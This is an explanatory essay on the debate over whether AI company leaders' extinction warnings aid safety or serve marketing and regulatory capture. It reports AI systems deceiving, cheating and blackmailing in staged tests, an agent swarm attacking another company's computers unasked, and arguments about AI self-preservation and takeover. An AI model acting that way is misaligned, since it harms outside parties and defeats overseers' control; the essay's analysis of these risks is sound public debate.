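# Do AI company leaders' warnings of human extinction help safety, or excuse continued racing?

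## What AI company leaders have said about extinction

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic train large general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The people who run these companies have said publicly that later versions of the technology could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity, yet they have continued to build it. The dispute that followed has mostly been about Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. People often call such executives and founders "lab leaders" because the companies that train the most capable models often call themselves labs.

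Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Lab leaders usually discuss it together with the risk that people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems. An "extinction-risk statement" is a lab leader's public warning of either outcome. Racing is developing more capable models as fast as possible because rivals are doing the same.

Some safety advocates value company leaders' statements about extinction for widening the Overton window, the range of opinions a person can voice in public without being dismissed as absurd. They also hope for a policy window, a short period in which a law or program previously out of reach can pass. Critics speak of safety-washing, which is using talk of safety, or minor safety measures, to look responsible without reducing the danger. They also speak of regulatory capture, in which the rules for an industry come to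 serve the firms they should restrain.

### Early warnings, 2015 to 2023

Altman was warning about AI in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine could cause extinction without malice. A program pursues whatever measure of success its makers give it, often in ways they did not foresee. Almost any goal could make use of resources that people now use, and most goals are easier to reach for a system that keeps itself running. A system that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" might therefore wipe people out while pursuing another goal, much as people kill bacteria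 when they wash their hands.

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the US and all other governments to regulate AI. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators their current capabilities. Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, and a person might have to approve each round of a program's self-improvement. He was not very optimistic that such measures would stop anything beyond accidents. He also hoped that rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because so much would depend on the first superhuman system. That hope gives developers who consider themselves the good guys a reason to race. He thanked Amodei and six others for reading drafts.

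In June 2015, Sam Altman said on stage at an Airbnb conference that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies", according to Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*. TechRadar's *'AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world'* has a looser transcription, in which AI would "sort of" lead there. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged the line at least partly a joke. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, recorded a more serious remark from the same interview, that if Altman were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

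After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Altman's remarks reached a mass audience. On stage with the journalist Connie Loizos in January 2023, he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". In *Open AI's Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence*, posted on 22 May that year, Altman and two OpenAI co-founders addressed why the company was building the technology at all, given the risks. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) answered that it would lead to a much better world than people can now imagine, and that stopping it would be both risky and difficult because more and more groups were able to build it.

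On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which made extinction a mainstream subject. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as preventing pandemics and nuclear war should be. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at the head of its list of notable signatories. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed. So did many scientists who don't run AI companies, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods on which current AI is based. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, AI professors from Chinese universities, and a former president of Estonia.

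The Center for AI Safety noted that no leader from Meta had signed. Musk, who had not yet announced xAI, is not among the notable signatories either. The signatories gave no probability of extinction and did not explain how it would come about. They asked for no particular law and promised nothing about their own conduct. These omissions presumably helped people with very different views to sign, and they also meant that a chief executive could sign and then train a larger model without contradicting the statement.

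### Numbers and hope, 2023 to 2025

That October, Amodei said on the investor Logan Bartlett's podcast that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization was somewhere between 10 and 25 percent. The figure combined failures of the models themselves with deliberate misuse by people and governments. A catastrophe on that scale could leave many people alive, so the figure was not an estimate of extinction, though journalists and campaigners often repeat it as one. In September 2025, at a conference held by the news site Axios, he put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent, which describes the outcome even more loosely.

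In the period between those two numbers, Amodei's best-known piece of writing was hopeful. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, describes a world in which powerful AI speeds up biology and economic growth and helps to bring peace. He later explained that he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for", which he thought both AI enthusiasts and safety advocates had failed to do.

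Altman's public manner had softened too. When the comedian Theo Von interviewed him at OpenAI's headquarters in July 2025, Von asked whether development ought to slow down and pressed him on jobs and children. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman agreed with almost all of Von's doubts and answered them with a hopeful vision. A few interviews and essays are weak evidence that either man changed his mind, and neither withdrew his earlier warnings. The figure Amodei gave in 2025 was at the top of his 2023 range. The leaders had changed what they chose to talk about at a time when, as Amodei later observed, political attention had shifted from AI's risks to its opportunities.

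### The essays of 2026

On 26 January 2026 Amodei returned to the risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of some 20,000 words on his own site (Amodei, 2026). He defined "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. He thought it might be only one or two years away. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. It would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the danger depends largely on whether it would. "Humanity needs to wake up," he wrote. In the next paragraph he added that "our odds are good", provided that people act decisively and carefully.

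Amodei placed himself between two camps on what such an AI would choose to do. The first holds that a model trained to follow instructions will never turn on anybody. Amodei replied that companies had already seen their models deceive, cheat and, in staged tests, blackmail. The second holds that training on many different tasks will teach a model to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them, and that this must end with humanity dead or powerless. Amodei called this reasoning, which is close to Altman's in 2015, a "vague conceptual argument" that its supporters mistake for proof.

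He called misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", though he rejected the view that it was "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He argued that models pick up strange behaviors for many reasons, that some of those behaviors will be persistent and destructive, and that in a far more capable model such a fault could threaten everyone. For example, a model might conclude from the way humans treat animals that it should exterminate humanity, or decide that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating all the other players.

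Later in the year, Amodei proposed firmer rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Governments would treat the most capable models somewhat as they treat aircraft, requiring third-party testing and having the power to block a release. He wrote that the strongest systems might eventually look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as well as to public safety, and would then need stricter measures.

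On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could move faster than anyone's ability to understand and control the results. Second, that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast of economic disaster, with worse to follow if nothing changed. News reports included it in a story about human survival, which is a separate claim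 and needs its own evidence.

Amodei called his remedy "pacing", a term companies have since used for deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models without stopping it. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, then agreement among companies in democratic countries, then agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He also wrote that the pause campaigners had asked for in 2023 "made little sense" at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers anything useful about controlling strong ones. By his own later account, there was no case for slowing down in the year he signed the extinction statement.

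Amodei's rivals answered within days. Altman said that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. He wrote on X that pacing did not mean stopping, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). In another post, on 14 September, he said AI progress could go very badly if people lost control of the future to AI, or if power concentrated in a single person or company. Musk posted, "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026).

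Two more essays appeared on 30 November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Amodei's came first, along with the news that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objected to the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with some fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that good choices could make it very small. This fits with his earlier percentages if they were estimates of where things were heading, but it makes it harder to hold him to them. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

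In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, his central claim that careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take that position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published theirs later the same day under the title *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and proposed limits on how far superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. They reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system might be out of human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they concluded that OpenAI would choose not to build superintelligence at all if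 doing so meant giving up human control over the future. Altman wrote on X, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," as quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*.

In 2015 Altman wrote about a machine that wipes people out, and by late 2026 he was writing about who would be in charge. Both count as extinction-risk statements, but a reader who saw only the later ones could easily miss that he once thought the worst case was everyone dying.

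### Whether they mean it, whether it is true, and what it does

Arguments about AI company leaders' statements on extinction tend to conflate whether the leaders believe what they say, whether the danger is real, and how the statements affect public opinion, law and the companies' own conduct. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open.

Altman's 2015 posts are the best evidence of sincerity in the record, because he had no AI company to advertise then, though he had recently invested in one that did safety research. The later statements are harder to judge, because many of them required no sacrifice from the speaker, so an insincere speaker would make them too. An act that a sincere person would be more willing to take than an insincere one would be better evidence. Even if Altman meant every word in 2015, he could still have been wrong. Amodei read those posts in draft,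 has worried about the same outcome for a decade, and now rejects a very similar argument for it. Both men can be sincere, but at least one of them is wrong about how strong that argument is.

Even proof that the danger is real would not show that warning about it helps. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language that reminded people of religion or science fiction. He thought a backlash was bound to follow, and by 2025 politicians were focused on AI's opportunities. Yet he considered the world "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than it had been in 2023. If he is right, the warnings were true but badly put, and politicians gave the danger less attention as it grew.

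A chief executive can believe that his product might end the world and also benefit from saying so. Critics of the companies are therefore also wrong to treat the benefit as evidence of insincerity, as they often do. Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it win large corporate customers, partly because the work that makes its models less dangerous also makes them more reliable. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, therefore called the January essay as much a marketing message as a call to action, but added that he was not accusing Amodei of insincerity.

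## The case that the warnings help safety

A warning can do good even if it also serves as marketing. People who welcome the warnings say that they made a strange subject respectable and that they carry weight because of who gives them. They also say that campaigners and employees can quote the warnings, and that a company that acts on its own warning leads its rivals to do the same. Each of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

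### Making the subject respectable

The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The organization wanted the statement to remove that obstacle, open up discussion, and "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously.

In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A group can lack common knowledge of something that every member knows. Suppose a hundred officials all worry about AI in private, and each would say so in public once ten colleagues had. Each thinks the others would laugh, so nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm that nobody else is worried. If somebody collects ten signatures in private and publishes them together, nobody has to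 go first. The other ninety can then follow because they know that colleagues share their worry, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. The sentence then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the result a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn* quotes him as saying that many people had been "silently speaking among each other". Hendrycks left policies out because he thought a list of 30 would have diluted the message.

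The advocates' best early example is a change of tone in government. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published a week after the statement, reported that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had shared it and written that his government was "looking very carefully at this". A few months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea that AI could cause extinction. The center contrasted her laughter with a new federal research plan that called for work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. However, such plans take months to write, so the week-old statement is unlikely to have caused it. Attitudes in Washington were probably changing already. Sunak was responding to the statement itself, but he committed to nothing.

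This argument only works if people were already privately worried, and perhaps few politicians were. Leticia García Martínez briefs British legislators for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding limits on the most powerful AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimated that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks. Legislators who had barely thought about the danger were not hiding a fear of it, so the signatures gave them information more than permission to speak.

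The list also gave officials little evidence of whether their colleagues shared the concerns of the scientists and executives who signed it. Few of its prominent signatories held public office, though Ted Lieu, a US congressman, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, did.

If the argument were wrong, worried officials would have kept talking only in private after May 2023, or would have spoken up and found that nobody joined them. Common knowledge makes a subject safer to raise but doesn't make it urgent, so a subject can become respectable and still slip down the agenda. Amodei thinks roughly this happened by 2025.

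### A maker who warns about his own product

People are more likely to believe a chief executive who warns about his own product than a competitor, a campaigner who dislikes the company, or someone who doesn't understand the technology. He knows the product better than outsiders do and profits when people trust it, so listeners conclude that he calls it dangerous because he believes it is. American courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand statements that damaged the person who made them, on the theory that people rarely invent facts that hurt them.

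García Martínez has seen this work with legislators. When she shows them the list of signatories, some are surprised or even uncomfortable to find the people who build the technology on it. She tells them that she felt the same and asked herself what was driving the concern. They then want an explanation, and she can begin to talk about how companies develop advanced AI.

How strongly a signature suggests that an executive believes in the danger depends on how likely he would have been to sign without believing in it. Suppose a believer has an 80 percent chance of signing and a nonbeliever has a 20 percent chance. A signature then multiplies the odds that the executive believes by four. But if nonbelievers want the publicity and have a 70 percent chance of signing, a signature multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, so it is almost no evidence of belief. These numbers are invented, but they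 show where the two sides disagree. Advocates think that calling a product deadly is bad for business, while critics think that calling it powerful enough to end the world is good for business.

Events in 2023 partly support each side. In March, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed a different open letter, which asked companies to stop developing the largest models for six months. Cheddar reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google declined to sign and rejected the pause. Two months later, leaders from all three companies signed a statement that asked nothing of them. They seem willing to admit danger only when doing so commits them to nothing.

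Meta's leaders didn't sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, though signing required little of them. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed when it came out. If signing was free advertising, the simplest explanation for Meta passing it up is that its leaders disagreed with the statement. In that case, the signatures are some evidence of what the signatories believed.

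An admission like this fails when the listener hears it as a sales pitch, and García Martínez has seen that happen too. Some legislators tell her that technology executives are exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. She calls this a fair concern, but supports the executives' warning by pointing to Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

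### Quoting the companies

Once an executive has warned of extinction in public, he can't control who uses the warning. García Martínez compares two ways to open a meeting with a legislator. If she says that AI could cause extinction, the legislator asks how, and she has to prove it on her own authority, which she thinks is too slight. If she says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of the leading companies have called for action on extinction risk, and hands over the list, the legislator reads the names (one remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates") and starts to take the subject seriously.

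ControlAI built its British campaign on this. It asks legislators to support a short text that cites those three groups and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staffers and members of Parliament who saw a draft said nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. But by May 2025, one in three of the legislators García Martínez had briefed had signed.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez described how the support grew. The first supporters were the hardest to win, because they took the greatest risk and had no colleagues to point to. The number of supporters rose steadily with the number of briefings from about 10 to between 40 and 50, then faster as supporters introduced their colleagues and members saw people they trusted taking part. We would expect this pattern if legislators each wait until enough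 others have spoken. It is better evidence for the common-knowledge argument than anything that happened in the week after the 2023 statement, because this list consisted of politicians.

ControlAI's campaign had more than 100 signatories by February 2026. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation of the campaign, ControlAI reported 125 by 5 May 2026, and two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill had followed. ControlAI (2026) also counted briefings with 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, and its mission statement also cites the chief executives' warnings.

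These figures come from the campaign itself, and nobody has tested how many members would sign after the same briefing without the executives' names. García Martínez credits other causes as well. Sexualized deepfakes had made the harm from AI concrete for many members, and visible progress had made the issue feel immediate. Constituents were also writing to their representatives through ControlAI's website. The executives' words helped open the conversation, but it is unknown how much they contributed to the result.

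The campaign has also gone beyond anything the executives asked for. As legislators came to understand the issue, ControlAI began to press for a ban on developing superintelligence for the foreseeable future, while Amodei calls even a pause undesirable. People who think the warnings help safety can fairly count this in their favor, because a company that warns about extinction cannot control which policies others base on the warning.

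Employees have used their companies' words in the same way. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on behalf of thirteen current and former staff, eleven of them from OpenAI. They listed risks up to and including human extinction, added that AI companies "themselves have acknowledged these risks", and quoted in their notes OpenAI's promise to "operate as if these risks are existential". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels for concerns, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. It is harder for a company to dismiss such employees as hysterical when it has described the same risks itself.

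The letter also suggests that this gave them little protection. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. To show that companies had admitted the danger, the signatories cited company documents. They cited the 2023 statement only as expert opinion, in the last of nine notes. An official document commits a company in a way that its chief executive's signature on someone else's statement doesn't.

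Quoting the warnings helps safety only if listeners act on them, and do something other than what the speaker wants. It would have failed if legislators had heard that the chief executives were worried and then simply asked them what to do.

### What the executives' names added to the scientists'

Hinton and Bengio are listed above all three chief executives on the 2023 statement, so it is reasonable to ask whether the executives were needed. The scientists and executives overlap. The center lists Hassabis and Amodei as "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures", and many of the listed scientists worked for AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Still, Hinton had just left Google and could speak freely, and Altman's opinion adds little to his on whether a future system could kill everyone.

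The executives did bring attention to the warning. The Center for AI Safety headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", but the New York Times headline credited "Industry Leaders", and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle ran *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. This is a small sample, but editors probably chose the executives because their worries about AI were more newsworthy than a professor's. Roose remarked on how unusual it was for companies to say that a technology they were "furiously racing to build" needed tighter regulation.

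That attention had a drawback. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* treated the statement as the industry's own, although a non-profit had written it and had taken it to independent experts first. The article quoted a critic who called it "self-serving hype". Because executives had signed, that charge attached to every signatory, including Hinton, against whom it would otherwise have been hard to make.

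The executives may have helped most by not denying the risk. If Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had said in 2023 that extinction was science fiction, any politician who preferred to do nothing could have quoted the people closest to the technology against academics who don't build it at the same scale. After the three signed that year's statement on extinction risk, such a politician had to rely on skeptical scientists or on Meta. The size of this effect is a matter of judgment, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had denied the risk.

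The scientists seem to have mattered more over time. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed-door briefing for lawmakers of both parties on the dangers of AI. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the expected speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. None of them runs an AI company. Sanders was also reportedly preparing a bill to ban companies from developing superintelligence, so he had his own reasons not to invite the executives. But his choice suggests that a politician who wants to be taken seriously on extinction no longer needs executives to speak at such a briefing.

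### The race to the top

Amodei also makes an argument he calls the "race to the top", which he described in September 2026 as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". Warnings alone could not start such a race. Anthropic has to build strong models so that rivals, recruits and customers pay attention to it, and adopt safety practices that rivals then feel pressure to copy.

In his November essay, Amodei described how this pressure works. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can use and detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the whole industry. Its practices also attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to match those practices. For example, many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done so, he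 writes, the other companies almost always become "much more interested in X". He says that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

Warnings give recruits and customers a reason to care about safety. An engineer who thinks AI is harmless has no reason to prefer an employer that tests for catastrophe. This account is plausible, but Amodei doesn't name a practice or company that changed, so outsiders can't check it.

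One case from 2026 is easier to check. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported. As the theory predicts, a company that issued a warning also made a promise that no law required, and its main rival matched the promise within days. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

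Amodei's example may have had limited influence. OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company that summer, so Altman had a strong motive to accept outside scrutiny regardless of what Amodei did. Musk wrote that Amodei was right but promised nothing for xAI. Amodei's essay also called on governments to require other leading companies to match Anthropic, which suggests he did not trust the race to the top to make them all do so.

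The race to the top reduces the danger only if rivals lose something by not copying a practice, and the practice makes AI safer, not just look responsible. The gain in safety must also outweigh the extra speed that another strong competitor brings to the field. Amodei partly concedes this last point, writing that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, and says the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead to keep to its mission.

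Mowshowitz replied in December 2026 that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing its rivals into both. Other companies copy its safety practices, but they also hurry toward superintelligence because Anthropic is hurrying. Whether the safety gains justify the extra speed depends on how safe the "top" is. The recruiting example doesn't settle that, and Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's version is "still woefully inadequate". He adds that Amodei weakens the case for leading by admitting that a company in second place can exert the same kind of pull, if less strongly.

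Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but sees a flaw in it. Candidates know Anthropic wants people who share its outlook, so some may praise X to get the job. Rivals then hear that X matters more to recruits than it does. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway, and he is probably right if X is useful. But the same pressure would spread X just as well if it were popular and useless.

Anthropic's early history shows that one company's restraint can fail to prevent a race. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalled that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race started anyway. The delay may show that Anthropic was sincere, but it gave OpenAI no reason to wait. Recruits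 and customers can reward a company only for practices they have heard of, and few had heard of the unreleased model.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to letting Amodei set the safety standards at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself. He thinks that regulation changes what companies find profitable, and that a race in which the leading company also chooses the safety standards is a poor substitute for rules that somebody else writes.

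## The case that the warnings excuse continued racing

Karpf doubts that the leading company should choose the safety standards, and so do people who disagree with him about almost everything else. Some of them think the danger of extinction is invented, and others think it is close to certain. Together they accuse the lab leaders of advertising their products, seeking rules that suit the biggest companies, drawing attention away from the harm AI already does, and admitting to a danger instead of ending it. Each accusation depends on different assumptions about whether the danger is real and whether the leaders mean what they say, so an answer to one may not answer another.

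### Advertising

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be true and still help sell AI. The industry spends enormous sums on a business model that remains speculative, and OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public. Serazio argues that investors will pay such prices only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and hardly anything sounds more powerful than one that could end civilization. Customers can likewise infer that a system able to wipe out humanity can handle everyday tasks such as answering email. Serazio thinks this works "intentional or not", so his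 argument doesn't depend on anyone having planned it.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a similar argument in Undark in 2023. He thought that most people who signed that year's statement on extinction risk were sincerely worried, but that "doomsaying is great marketing." Such warnings can speed up the development they warn about, because a business that hears how powerful AI is may fear being left behind without it, and a government may decide that it must not let China develop it first.

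Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and turns them into dangers. Meta scientist Yann LeCun recommended Vinsel's essay in a post, describing criti-hype as work that magnifies imagined dangers and mirrors the advocates' own hype (LeCun, 2023). A VICE podcast on Vinsel's idea applied it to fears that AI will fire nuclear missiles or turn people into paperclips. Vinsel had critics in mind, but a chief executive who warns about his own product both promotes and criticizes it.

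In 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to a group of large corporations and, eventually, the US government. The libertarian site Mises Wire called the announcement a marketing coup, because alarm about the model's effect on cybersecurity reinforced the idea that Anthropic made the most capable models.

If talk of extinction sells AI, the executives who profit most from AI should be spreading it. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked whether they were in a December 2024 article for Obsolete, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms. The market value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large models, had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in about two years. Lovely reviewed public statements by the leaders of these companies and found that only Musk had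 explicitly said AI could threaten humanity's existence.

The others mostly played the risk down or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI that rivals people across the board. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". By 2024 he said only that models due in the next year posed no such risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but didn't answer a question about extinction. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning when he said humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, but the CBS program that interviewed him presented this as a remark about fake images and disinformation.

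Lovely also cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which reports that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a private meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg reportedly didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. If so, at least one executive expected fear of AI to hurt him more than it helped.

One weakness of the survey is that most of these companies had large businesses before the AI boom, in phones, online advertising, cloud computing or chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI and the prospect of better AI. Fear might therefore hurt Microsoft and help OpenAI. Lovely partly answers this by showing that the AI companies had also grown quieter. In November 2023, six months after signing the extinction statement, Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 essay, the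 only downside he specified was disruption to jobs. Lovely thinks that investors, lawyers and regulators had made it risky for executives to speak frankly, though he allows that they may simply have changed their minds.

But the lab leaders returned to darker warnings in 2026, as their companies prepared to sell shares. That timing fits Serazio's account better than Lovely's, although the attack on Hugging Face that summer gave the leaders another reason to speak.

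Serazio's own research also complicates his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and names entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency as their themes, which suggests that companies choose reassurance when they pay for airtime. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, and frightening people seems a poor way to fix that. Anthropic apparently sees public hostility as bad for its business. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), CNBC reported that the company would list backlash against AI as a risk in the documents for its share sale. This is only weak evidence, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings.

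The argument that the warnings work as advertising is most plausible for investors and ambitious recruits, who want to be part of something enormous. It is less plausible for the public, and it can't explain why anyone came to believe in the danger, because the belief is older than the companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian legislators that the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", since researchers had been raising these concerns for decades (testimony on openparliament.ca). He accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

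Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It* that superintelligence would kill everyone. On a page of the book's website, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they write that they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that the plan was foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also note that many people with no product to sell share the worry. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies, guessed in 2023 that there was perhaps a 15 percent chance of AI killing everyone. Their main point is that an executive's motives are not evidence of how a superintelligent machine would behave.

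Yudkowsky and Soares don't trust the executives either. They observe that Altman left out his 2015 warning when he addressed Congress in 2023, where he listed concerns ranging from privacy and children's safety to economic effects. That omission would be odd if he were trying to frighten lawmakers into action, and it suggests that his warnings depend on his audience. But an employee at a leading AI company told Lovely that, after private discussions with nearly everyone relevant, they thought the concern was usually genuine. This is one anonymous insider's opinion, but it comes from someone who heard what the founders said without a public audience.

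### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

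A large company can gain from a rule that it also has to obey, because many rules cost large and small companies about the same. If an audit cost $5 million, a company that spends $5 billion a year would hardly notice, but a startup with $10 million would lose half its money. Public fear gives politicians a reason to pass such rules. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* contrasts audits with product liability, under which a company pays for the damage its product does. Liability grows with a product's reach, so it would cost Anthropic far more than a startup. The column points out that Amodei's September essay doesn't mention liability.

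Amodei also wrote in that essay that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled talks between companies about the pace of development. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Sacks responded by telling the companies to "stop pretending" that they needed antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. Amodei had also named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. Sacks disputed its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Townhall added that Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, funds groups that helped spread Coxon's post.

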